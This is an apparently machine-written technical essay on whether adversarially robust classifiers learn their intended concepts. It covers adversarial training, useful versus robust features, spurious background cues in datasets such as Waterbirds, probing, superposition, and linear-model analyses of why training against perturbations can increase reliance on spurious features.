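# Whether adversarially robust classifiers have learned the concept they detect

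## What a robust classifier guarantees and what learning a concept requires

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal in them or messages by whether they describe an injury. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which have many numerical weights that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. A classifier is adversarially robust if such alterations do not change its answer. Researchers have pursued robustness mostly for security, but it can also serve as evidence of what a network has learned. If its answers stay the same under these alterations, perhaps it has learned the category its designers had in mind rather than an accidental pattern in the training data.

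That category is the intended concept, for example "describes an injury" as careful human judges would apply the phrase. Being robust and having learned the concept are different properties, and how much evidence one provides for the other depends on exactly how each is defined.

### Small perturbations and adversarial training

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to an input x, a long list of numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 numbers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the function as dividing the space of all possible inputs into labelled regions separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial perturbation d is a small change to the input that puts x + d on the wrong side of a boundary. Random noise has to be very strong to change the label an ordinarily trained network assigns,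 but for virtually any input a tiny, well-chosen change is enough.

A norm measures how small the perturbation d is. The l-infinity norm of d is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a common budget is 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, so the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the norm is only a proxy for what people can perceive. A classifier that resists attacks under one norm also may not resist them under another.

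Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has mostly followed, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues approximate with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a point within the budget, works out which direction raises the loss for each pixel, and takes a small step that way. It then pulls the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered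 inputs. If the true inner maximum is small enough for a given input, no attack within the budget succeeds on that input, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks that exceed the budget.

Robust accuracy measures how well the training has worked. It is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Real attacks only approximate the worst perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. Certification methods avoid this problem by proving that no change within the budget alters the label, but they require considerable computation.

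In 2017 the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained image classifiers. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack ranges from 26% to 64%. Compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust ones are less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and the leading image classifiers still fail on about a quarter or more of attacked inputs.

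### Why robustness does not imply the concept

Write c(x) for the label that careful human judges would give to x. The two properties are then:

- Robustness: f(x + d) = f(x), for every tested input x and every d within the budget.
- Having the concept: f(x) = c(x), for every input x that matters.

Robustness compares the classifier with itself. The human judgement c does not appear in it at all.

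A classifier that has the concept is also robust, provided that slightly altered inputs are among those it must classify correctly and that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. In that case, f(x + d) = c(x + d) = c(x) = f(x). (If an allowed change does alter the true category, keeping the old answer is a mistake, which researchers call excessive invariance.) Adversarial examples are therefore evidence that a classifier lacks the concept, as well as a security problem. Mądry and colleagues took them to demonstrate that the networks of 2017 were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". But inferring that a robust classifier has the concept reverses the conditional, which is a fallacy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call resistance to norm-bounded changes a necessary but not sufficient condition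 even for robustness in the everyday sense.

A classifier can be perfectly robust without having learned anything. If it labels every input "harmless", no perturbation can change its answer, whatever the norm or perturbation budget.

Researchers don't report stability alone. They report robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers. A classifier that labels every message harmless has a robust accuracy of 50% on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless messages, but 99% on one where 99 messages in 100 are harmless. A classifier with high robust accuracy on a balanced test set agrees with the human label on most test inputs and in a small neighbourhood around each. Its behaviour outside those neighbourhoods remains unknown. Test inputs also normally come from the same source as the training data, so any regularity peculiar to that source is present in both.

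Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network, without adversarial training, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with that layout can distinguish these rules. Robustness testing would not obviously help, because moving a star from one corner to another changes the pixels far more than such tests usually allow.

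### A bird classifier that reads the background

A less artificial case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, reports that 95% of the training waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both kinds of background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

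In Waterbirds, the bird itself, including its bill, feet and plumage, is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object, and spurious attributes as those that tend to occur alongside it without being part of it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a more statistical definition, in which core features keep the same relation to the label when the training and test distributions differ, and spurious features do not. The two definitions agree on Waterbirds but can disagree elsewhere. If every duck in a bird classifier's training and test data were on water, the statistical definition would count the water as a core feature, even though it is no part of what makes something a duck. The *Salient ImageNet* definition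 is therefore the right one for asking whether a classifier has learned a concept.

A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a trained classifier relies on it. A classifier that uses only the background would be right 95% of the time on data with the training proportions. It may also be very robust, since a lake and a bamboo forest usually differ by much more than 4 steps in 255 over most of the picture. Its robust accuracy could then come close to 95% even though it uses no information about the birds. It would score 50% on the evenly split test set and zero on waterbirds in forests.

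Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, again without adversarial training, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would have got every mismatched picture wrong, so this one evidently used both the bird and its surroundings. Minimising the loss on the worst group, together with stronger regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly), raised the worst-group accuracy to about 85%. The shortcut is therefore avoidable, at least when someone has noticed it and labelled the groups. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to shifts between such groups, not to small perturbations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites two 2020 studies for the finding that adversarial robustness does not carry over to distribution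 shift. Waterbirds is still in use, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), whose experiments include a model that handles both images and text and is instructed to ignore the background.

### Three meanings of "has learned the concept"

So far "having the concept" has meant giving the right answers, but people often mean more by it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) acknowledge in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that there is no agreed standard for what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which a concept is an ability, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Others hold that concepts are mental representations, items in the mind that cause thought and behaviour. Claims about classifiers vary in much the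 same way.

The weakest claim is that the classifier agrees with people on new inputs. Researchers can test this by comparing its labels with human labels on data from other sources, with different backgrounds, cameras or writers. The test's reliability depends on the quality of the inputs and the human judges. Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to sort abstract drawings into 18 classes after seeing three examples of each, and the majority answer matched the defined class only 63% of the time, in part because crisp and fuzzy outlines were hard to tell apart. This is why the definition of c requires careful judges. Robust accuracy provides some evidence of agreement, but only close to the test inputs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust ImageNet classifiers with human observers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and they recommend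 treating robustness and human alignment as distinct properties.

A stronger claim is that the classifier answers "waterbird" because of the bird. Agreement cannot establish this if every new waterbird is also on water. An intervention that changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed can establish it. Lovering and Pavlick did this by rendering the same drawing twice, changing only one defining attribute and keeping all sizes and positions equal. For birds, one would change the background behind the same duck, then change the duck in front of the same lake. An adversarial attack is also an intervention, but a very weak one. A classifier that survives it does not rely decisively on anything a change of size ε can erase, such as faint high-frequency patterns, but the attack does not test whether the classifier relies on the lake.

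The strongest claim is that something inside the network represents the concept. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to predict whether, say, a horse is in the picture. High probe accuracy is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 object concepts on an ordinary ImageNet network. For each concept, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were all pictures the first had wrongly flagged, so the second horse probe was trained without any pictures of horses. Across all concepts, the second probes still detected the correct concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for chance. Much of what a normal horse probe detects is presumably things that often appear with horses.

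Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A network might encode the duck perfectly well and still base its decision on the lake. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) states that probes cannot directly measure causal properties. Testing for use again requires intervening, this time on the activations, to see whether the output changes as it should. Lovering and Pavlick tried a version of this by deleting the part of the activations that encoded one attribute. Their networks, which were not adversarially trained, had passed the tests on inputs and outputs but did not behave as expected after the deletion. The deletion method removed only linearly encoded information, though, which may explain the result.

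### Small changes in text

All of the above assumes a way to measure the size of a change, and there is no agreed measure for text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that norms are incompatible with discrete sequences of varying length. It instead uses edit distance, the number of words or word pieces that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and certifies that f gives the same label to every text within r edits. That is a real guarantee, but edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. "The fall broke his arm" and "the fall nearly broke his arm" are one insertion apart, and only the first describes an injury. If a certificate for either sentence covers a single insertion or deletion, f must give both sentences the same label.

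One can try to bound the change in meaning instead. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects that measuring semantic similarity is itself an unsolved problem, and that the models used to measure it have adversarial examples of their own. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) tested two programs that attack text classifiers by swapping words in ways meant to preserve the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the programs' rewrites average scores of 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving meaning, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. Some of the "errors" that such attacks provoke may therefore be correct classifications of texts whose meaning has changed.

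For large language models, the bound has mostly disappeared. Rando and colleagues observe that attackers may usually submit any input, and that the best attacks often come from human experts rather than optimisation. A robust text classifier is therefore usually one that has withstood a stated list of rewrites, or a particular group of people paid or invited to defeat it. Its robust accuracy depends on who attacked it and what they thought to try, and there is no ε to define the limits of the guarantee.

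## How useful, robust and relevant features come apart

Robust accuracy describes a whole classifier. Identifying the cues that make it robust requires definitions that apply to a single cue. Researchers mostly use the definitions from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper attributes adversarial examples to cues in ordinary training data that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse. Networks learn to use these cues because nothing in ordinary training discourages it.

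### Definitions of useful and robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, which makes features in different units comparable. Then, for positive numbers ρ and γ:

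- f is ρ-useful if E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful if E[ inf over allowed d of y f(x + d) ] ≥ γ.

The product y f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how well the two correlate. The "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can push that product to with an allowed change d, chosen separately for each input. Since the attacker may change nothing, a feature is never more useful under attack than without one, and every robust feature is also useful. A feature is useful but non-robust if the average of y f(x) is clearly positive but the average of the "inf" is negative, which means an attacker can turn the feature into evidence for the wrong label.

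In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and returns the sign of the total. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training pushes the network towards robust features, because the attacker reverses the non-robust ones and so raises the loss of a network that depends on them.

Usefulness depends on the data distribution, and robustness depends on the norm and the perturbation budget as well. The intended concept appears in neither definition. No calculation from x, y and ε can settle whether a feature is relevant, in the sense of being a core feature. Relevance is therefore a third property. It can occur with or without each of the other two, as these examples for a waterbird classifier illustrate:

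| | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The outline of a large bird with a long neck | The lake or forest that fills most of the picture |
| Useful but non-robust | The fine texture of the plumage | A faint noise pattern from the camera that took most of the waterbird pictures |
| Not useful | Feathers, which landbirds have as well | The time of day, if it varies in the same way for both kinds of bird |

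### A weak object cue and a strong background cue

An artificial example with two numbers per input shows exactly how usefulness, robustness and relevance differ. The first number is an object cue, which always equals 0.1y, where y is the label. The second is a background cue, which equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Both labels are equally common, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.2.

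The object cue has a standard deviation of 0.1, so scaling it to unit variance means multiplying it by 10. Its usefulness is then 1, the highest possible value. The attacker can shift the raw cue by 0.2 against the label, which takes 2 off the scaled cue and leaves −1. The background cue already has unit variance. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the attack lowers this only to 0.7. A classifier that uses the sign of just one cue performs as follows:

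| Cue used | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy once backgrounds are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Background | 0.9 | 0.7 | 95% | 95% | 50% |

No classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy here. Two inputs with opposite labels can share the background value +1 and differ only in the object cue, which is 0.1 for label +1 and −0.1 for label −1. The attacker can set both cues to 0, which makes the inputs identical, so the best strategy is to predict the label from the background. Perfectly successful adversarial training at this budget could therefore produce a classifier that ignores the object entirely, although only experiments can show whether real adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds.

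The outcome depends on the attacker's budget. At 0.05, the attacker cannot change the sign of the object cue, and a classifier that uses only the object has 100% robust accuracy. The background still has higher robust usefulness, 0.85 against 0.5, because this measure averages how far the attacker can move a feature, and a feature can move a long way without changing sign. Robust usefulness and robust accuracy can therefore rank features differently.

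Goh (2019) derived a general formula for linear features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, one of several published comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper. If f is a weighted sum of the input values, scaled to unit variance, then:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (size of the weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

For an l-infinity budget, the size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values. The object cue loses 0.2 × 1/0.1 = 2 and the background cue loses 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2, as above. A linear feature is therefore robust when it varies a lot across the data relative to the size of the weights needed to compute it, which can be as true of a large lake in the background as of a large bird.

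Goh also found a weakness in the definitions. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile pattern unrelated to the label can count as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this, but argued that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results.

### A dataset rebuilt from robust features

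The first of those experiments tested whether ordinary training produces a robust classifier when the training pictures contain mainly robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and proceeded in four steps:

1. They adversarially trained a network with an l2 budget of 0.5. For any picture x, the layer before the output gives a list of activations g(x), which they treated as the network's features.
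2. For each training picture x with label y, they picked another training picture at random. They altered it in 1,000 small steps to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
3. They gave the altered picture the label y. Whatever remains of the randomly picked picture has, on average, no correlation with this label.
4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test pictures.

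As a control, they rebuilt the dataset a second time with an ordinarily trained network in the first step. The accuracies were:

| Training method and data | Unaltered pictures | Attack, l2 budget 0.25 | Attack, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
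| Ordinary, rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network never saw an attacked picture during training, yet it resisted many attacks. The content of the training pictures can therefore provide some robustness by itself. But most of the robustness of the adversarially trained network is missing at the larger budget, and later tests with stronger attacks found even less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacked a network trained on such a dataset with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and measured 12.4% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network kept 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. (A change of 8/255 to every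 colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an l2 length of about 1.7, so this attack is much larger than the original ones.)

Crawford and colleagues also investigated why the robustness is lost. They rebuilt the dataset again, this time using the features of the network trained on the rebuilt pictures. The new pictures looked like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that ordinary training had found non-robust features in the supposedly robust dataset. They explain this by saying that robust features contain non-robust ones as components, and an ordinarily trained network can use the components alone.

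The experiment also doesn't show whether the features are relevant. The rebuilt pictures contain whatever the adversarially trained network responded to, so if it had recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them, the pictures would have kept the sky.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset in which the visible content of every picture points to the wrong label:

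1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose the next class in a fixed order as the target, so that every bird had the target "cat".
3. They perturbed the picture within an l2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the target class. To a person, the picture still shows an ordinary bird.
4. They labelled the picture with the target class, trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

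A network that learned from the visible content would call real birds "cat" and get almost every test picture wrong. The new network was right on 43.7% of them, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave the shifted label, the one that matched the visible content of its training pictures, only 16.2% of the time. So it had learned something about real cats from pictures of birds with an imperceptible perturbation. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network was right on only 5.8% of the test pictures and gave the shifted label to 65.5%.

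The researchers also ran a version with random targets, which gave a higher accuracy of 63.3% but is harder to interpret. A perturbation can push a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and a network may learn from that push when the visible content is unrelated to the label. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training on the random-target data, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target data. The 43.7% result is therefore the stronger evidence that non-robust features are useful by themselves. It also rules out the mixtures of useful and useless features that Goh described in the other comment, because the attack would have changed only the useless part, and the useful part would still have pointed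 to the visible class.

Later repetitions found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. Crawford and colleagues obtained 33.4% with fixed targets and 62.0% with random ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the random-target version to medical images, which a radiologist would see as unchanged scans with wrong labels. Because it uses random targets, small shifts in robust features may explain part of its result.

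The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain information that helps classify new, unaltered pictures. A classifier's ordinary accuracy can therefore come partly from cues that people don't notice. The experiment does not show that these cues are spurious, since a pattern too faint for people to see may still come from the animal's fur.

### Fragile parts of meaningful features

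Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that non-robust features often respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The alternative is that these features respond to artefacts of the dataset unconnected with anything a person would recognise.

They combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues to decide between these possibilities. They trained networks on the relabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which supposedly only robust features were useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23%, depending on how robust the network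 used to rebuild the test pictures was. The network trained with fixed targets scored between 11% and 14%. On ImageNet-9, which has nine animal groups and a chance level of 11%, the scores were 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with fixed targets.

The fixed-target scores matter most because robust features count against the right answer there, so they can only lower the score. The CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance, and ImageNet-9 gives clearer support. Even the ImageNet-9 result links non-robust features only to the features of a robust network. Springer and colleagues treat a robust network's features as meaningful, citing evidence that people find them easier to interpret, but a robust feature may also be spurious, such as a lake. The fine pattern of ripples on the lake would then be a fragile part of a robust, spurious feature, and it would pass the same test.

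Li and colleagues viewed non-robust features less favourably. They compared four ways of training a network, three of which use no labels (one has the network fill in hidden parts of a picture). For each, they divided the accuracy from non-robust features alone by the accuracy from complete pictures. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for robust features. They conclude that non-robust features mostly help with the kind of training that produced them. This reasonably tests how general a feature is, but not whether it is relevant, since a background can be informative under every kind of training. Neither group tested relevance directly, for example by removing the whiskers from pictures of cats.

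If Springer and colleagues are right about even some non-robust features, adversarial training partly hinders concept learning, because it discourages a network from using details that belong to the concept and would help it when the larger pattern is hidden or ambiguous.

### Attacks that do not use predictive features

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attack can succeed without changing any predictive feature, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. He searched for perturbations that fool one ordinary network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still give the right answer. These perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack on the chosen network also fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated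 the fixed-target relabelling with these perturbations, the network trained on the relabelled pictures was right on only 2.5% of unaltered ones, so the perturbations contained nothing to learn about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford and colleagues call such attacks adversarial bugs and have measured how common they are. They train four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compare the copies' average output on the original picture and on the attacked one. They then divide the difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies' average output barely changes, so the attack exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network. A score of 1 means the output changes as much as it typically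 does between, for example, an ordinary picture of a bird and one of a cat.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of the successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 37% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. The average change needed to alter predictive features was about 3/255 for the ordinary network and about 13/255 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore seems both to make a network's features harder to alter and to remove some of its peculiar flaws.

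Only the first is about which features the network uses. Crawford and colleagues found that another method mainly achieves the second. This method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, while the change needed to alter predictive features stayed the same on average. A network can thus become more robust at small budgets with no sign that it has moved to more robust features, let alone more relevant ones.

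The measure relies on the assumption that copies of a network learn the same features. If one copy learned a useful feature that the others missed, an attack on that feature would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some networks and datasets and that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum.

### Superposition and dropped features

Another line of work looks for the effect of adversarial training inside the network. A layer with n neurons can represent at most n features along directions that are all at right angles to one another. Superposition means that it represents more features than that, along directions that partly overlap. ("Feature" here means a property that the network represents internally, whether or not it correlates with a label.) Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. The layer's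 activations are then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j by projecting them onto vⱼ gives:

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum after aⱼ is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one input, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly at once. If fifty features each overlap with the direction for "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.25.

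*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though vulnerability can have other causes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small artificial networks. Their evidence for real image networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as sums of a few features each, and these worked better on more robust networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition.

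In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. Elimadi tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 input values into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen inputs by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Most inputs were zero in any one example, and the test covered four levels of sparsity (the share of inputs that are zero). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels. An ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two highest levels.

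The match is exact partly because the experiment's design makes it easy. The attacker's l2 budget was about 1, a tenth of the average length of an input, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. The attacker could therefore overwrite a weak feature completely but change a strong one by only a fraction. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", and Elimadi calls the correspondence with Ilyas and colleagues' definition an approximation. Nobody has yet shown the same selective dropping in a full-sized classifier.

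Elimadi chose the strong features at random, so their meaning could not have influenced which ones the network kept. In such a network, adversarial training would remove a core feature with a weak signal, like the object cue of 0.1 in the earlier example.

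## How training against perturbations can increase reliance on irrelevant features

Adversarial training can discard a core feature that is weak enough for the attacker to erase. It can also move weight away from a core feature that is strong and almost free of noise. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explained why this happens in a linear model. They also found that most of the adversarially trained image networks they tested relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks of the same design. The effect depends heavily on the attacker's norm, and later work has found conditions under which it reverses.

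### How spreading weight limits an attacker

The linear model predicts a number Y rather than a category. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the features, θ·X = θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ + …. Y depends only on the core features and some noise. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y, so with enough data, ordinary training gives them a weight of zero.

An attacker who changes the features by d shifts the prediction by θ·d. Suppose the predictor puts a weight of 1 on a single core feature and the attacker's perturbation can have an l2 length of at most 0.5. The attacker can shift the prediction by 0.5 by changing that feature by 0.5. Now suppose a spurious feature is almost a copy of the core one, and the predictor gives each a weight of 0.5. Predictions on unperturbed inputs hardly change, but the attacker would now have to change both features by 0.5 to get the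 same shift. That perturbation would have length 0.71, which exceeds the limit. The largest equal change within the limit is 0.354 per feature, which shifts the prediction by 0.354 instead of 0.5.

The second feature helps only because the predictor can put some of its weight there. A second core feature would work equally well, so adversarial training does not favor spurious features as such. But it encourages the use of any feature that correlates with the label, and in photographs many of those features are in the background.

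In general, the attacker can shift the prediction by at most εn, where n is the dual norm of the weights. (The lp and lq norms are dual to each other if 1/p + 1/q = 1.) How much the predictor gains by splitting its weight depends on which norm limits the attacker:

| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm n of the weights | n for weights (1, 0) | n for weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, the sum of the absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 1 | 0.5 |
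| l2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| l-infinity | Sum of the absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight doesn't help against an l-infinity attacker, who may change every feature by the full ε at once.

### The loss under attack

Spreading weight also has a cost, because the spurious feature is a noisier guide to Y. Moayeri and colleagues derived a formula that combines the two effects. They assume that the features and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, and they measure loss by the squared error. Let e = Y − θ·X be the error without an attack, and s its standard deviation. Then:

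1. The attack turns the error into e − θ·d. By Hölder's inequality, the size of θ·d is at most εn, and some allowed d reaches this limit with either sign. The attacker picks the sign that makes the error larger, so its size becomes |e| + εn.
2. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives E[e²] + 2εn E|e| + ε²n².
3. Since e is Gaussian with mean zero, E[e²] = s² and E|e| = c₁s, where c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.798.
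4. Substituting these and completing the square, with c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.363, gives:

loss = c₂s² + (c₁s + εn)²

Without an attack, ε is 0 and the loss is s², so ordinary training minimises the error alone. Adversarial training allows a larger error if the weights become small enough in the dual norm. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the same expression for l-infinity attacks, in the expanded form of step 2. Moayeri and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex in the weights, so a numerical search will not get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution.

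### A worked example

In one example, a core feature X₁ has variance 1, and Y = X₁ + noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature is X₂ = X₁ + separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The perturbation budget is 0.5. One predictor uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and another weights both features equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

For the shared weights, s² = 0.1² + 0.5² × 0.3² = 0.0325, so s is 0.180. Their Euclidean length is 0.707. The loss under an l2 attack is then 0.363 × 0.0325 + (0.798 × 0.180 + 0.5 × 0.707)², which is about 0.259. The other entries follow in the same way:

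| Weights | No attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack | No attack, X₂ now independent of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0325 | 0.259 | 0.426 | 0.53 |

Without an attack, the core-only predictor has less than a third of the loss of the shared-weight predictor. Under the l2 attack, the shared-weight predictor has the lower loss. Reducing the core-only predictor's weight to about 0.93 lowers its loss only slightly, to 0.322.

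The last column gives the ordinary loss when X₂ keeps its variance but is no longer related to X₁. The loss of the shared weights rises to 0.53, sixteen times what it was, while the core-only predictor's loss does not change.

In this example, even a tiny l2 budget makes the model use the spurious feature to some extent. Moving a small weight b from X₁ to X₂ shortens the weight vector by about b but adds only 0.09b² to the error variance. For small b, the benefit of the shorter vector always outweighs the added variance.

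Under an l-infinity attack, the best predictor uses only X₁. Any weight on X₂ adds as much to the sum of absolute weights as the same weight on X₁, and it also adds noise.

That changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If X₂ is replaced with 3X₂ and the budget stays at 0.5, the predictor needs a weight of only 0.167 on the feature to get the same contribution. Its error stays the same, but its absolute weights add up to 0.667 instead of 1, and the loss under the l-infinity attack falls from 0.426 to 0.240, well below the core feature's loss of 0.340. Which feature does better under attack depends on how far the attacker can move each one compared with how far it varies naturally, as with the strong background cue and weak object cue in the earlier example.

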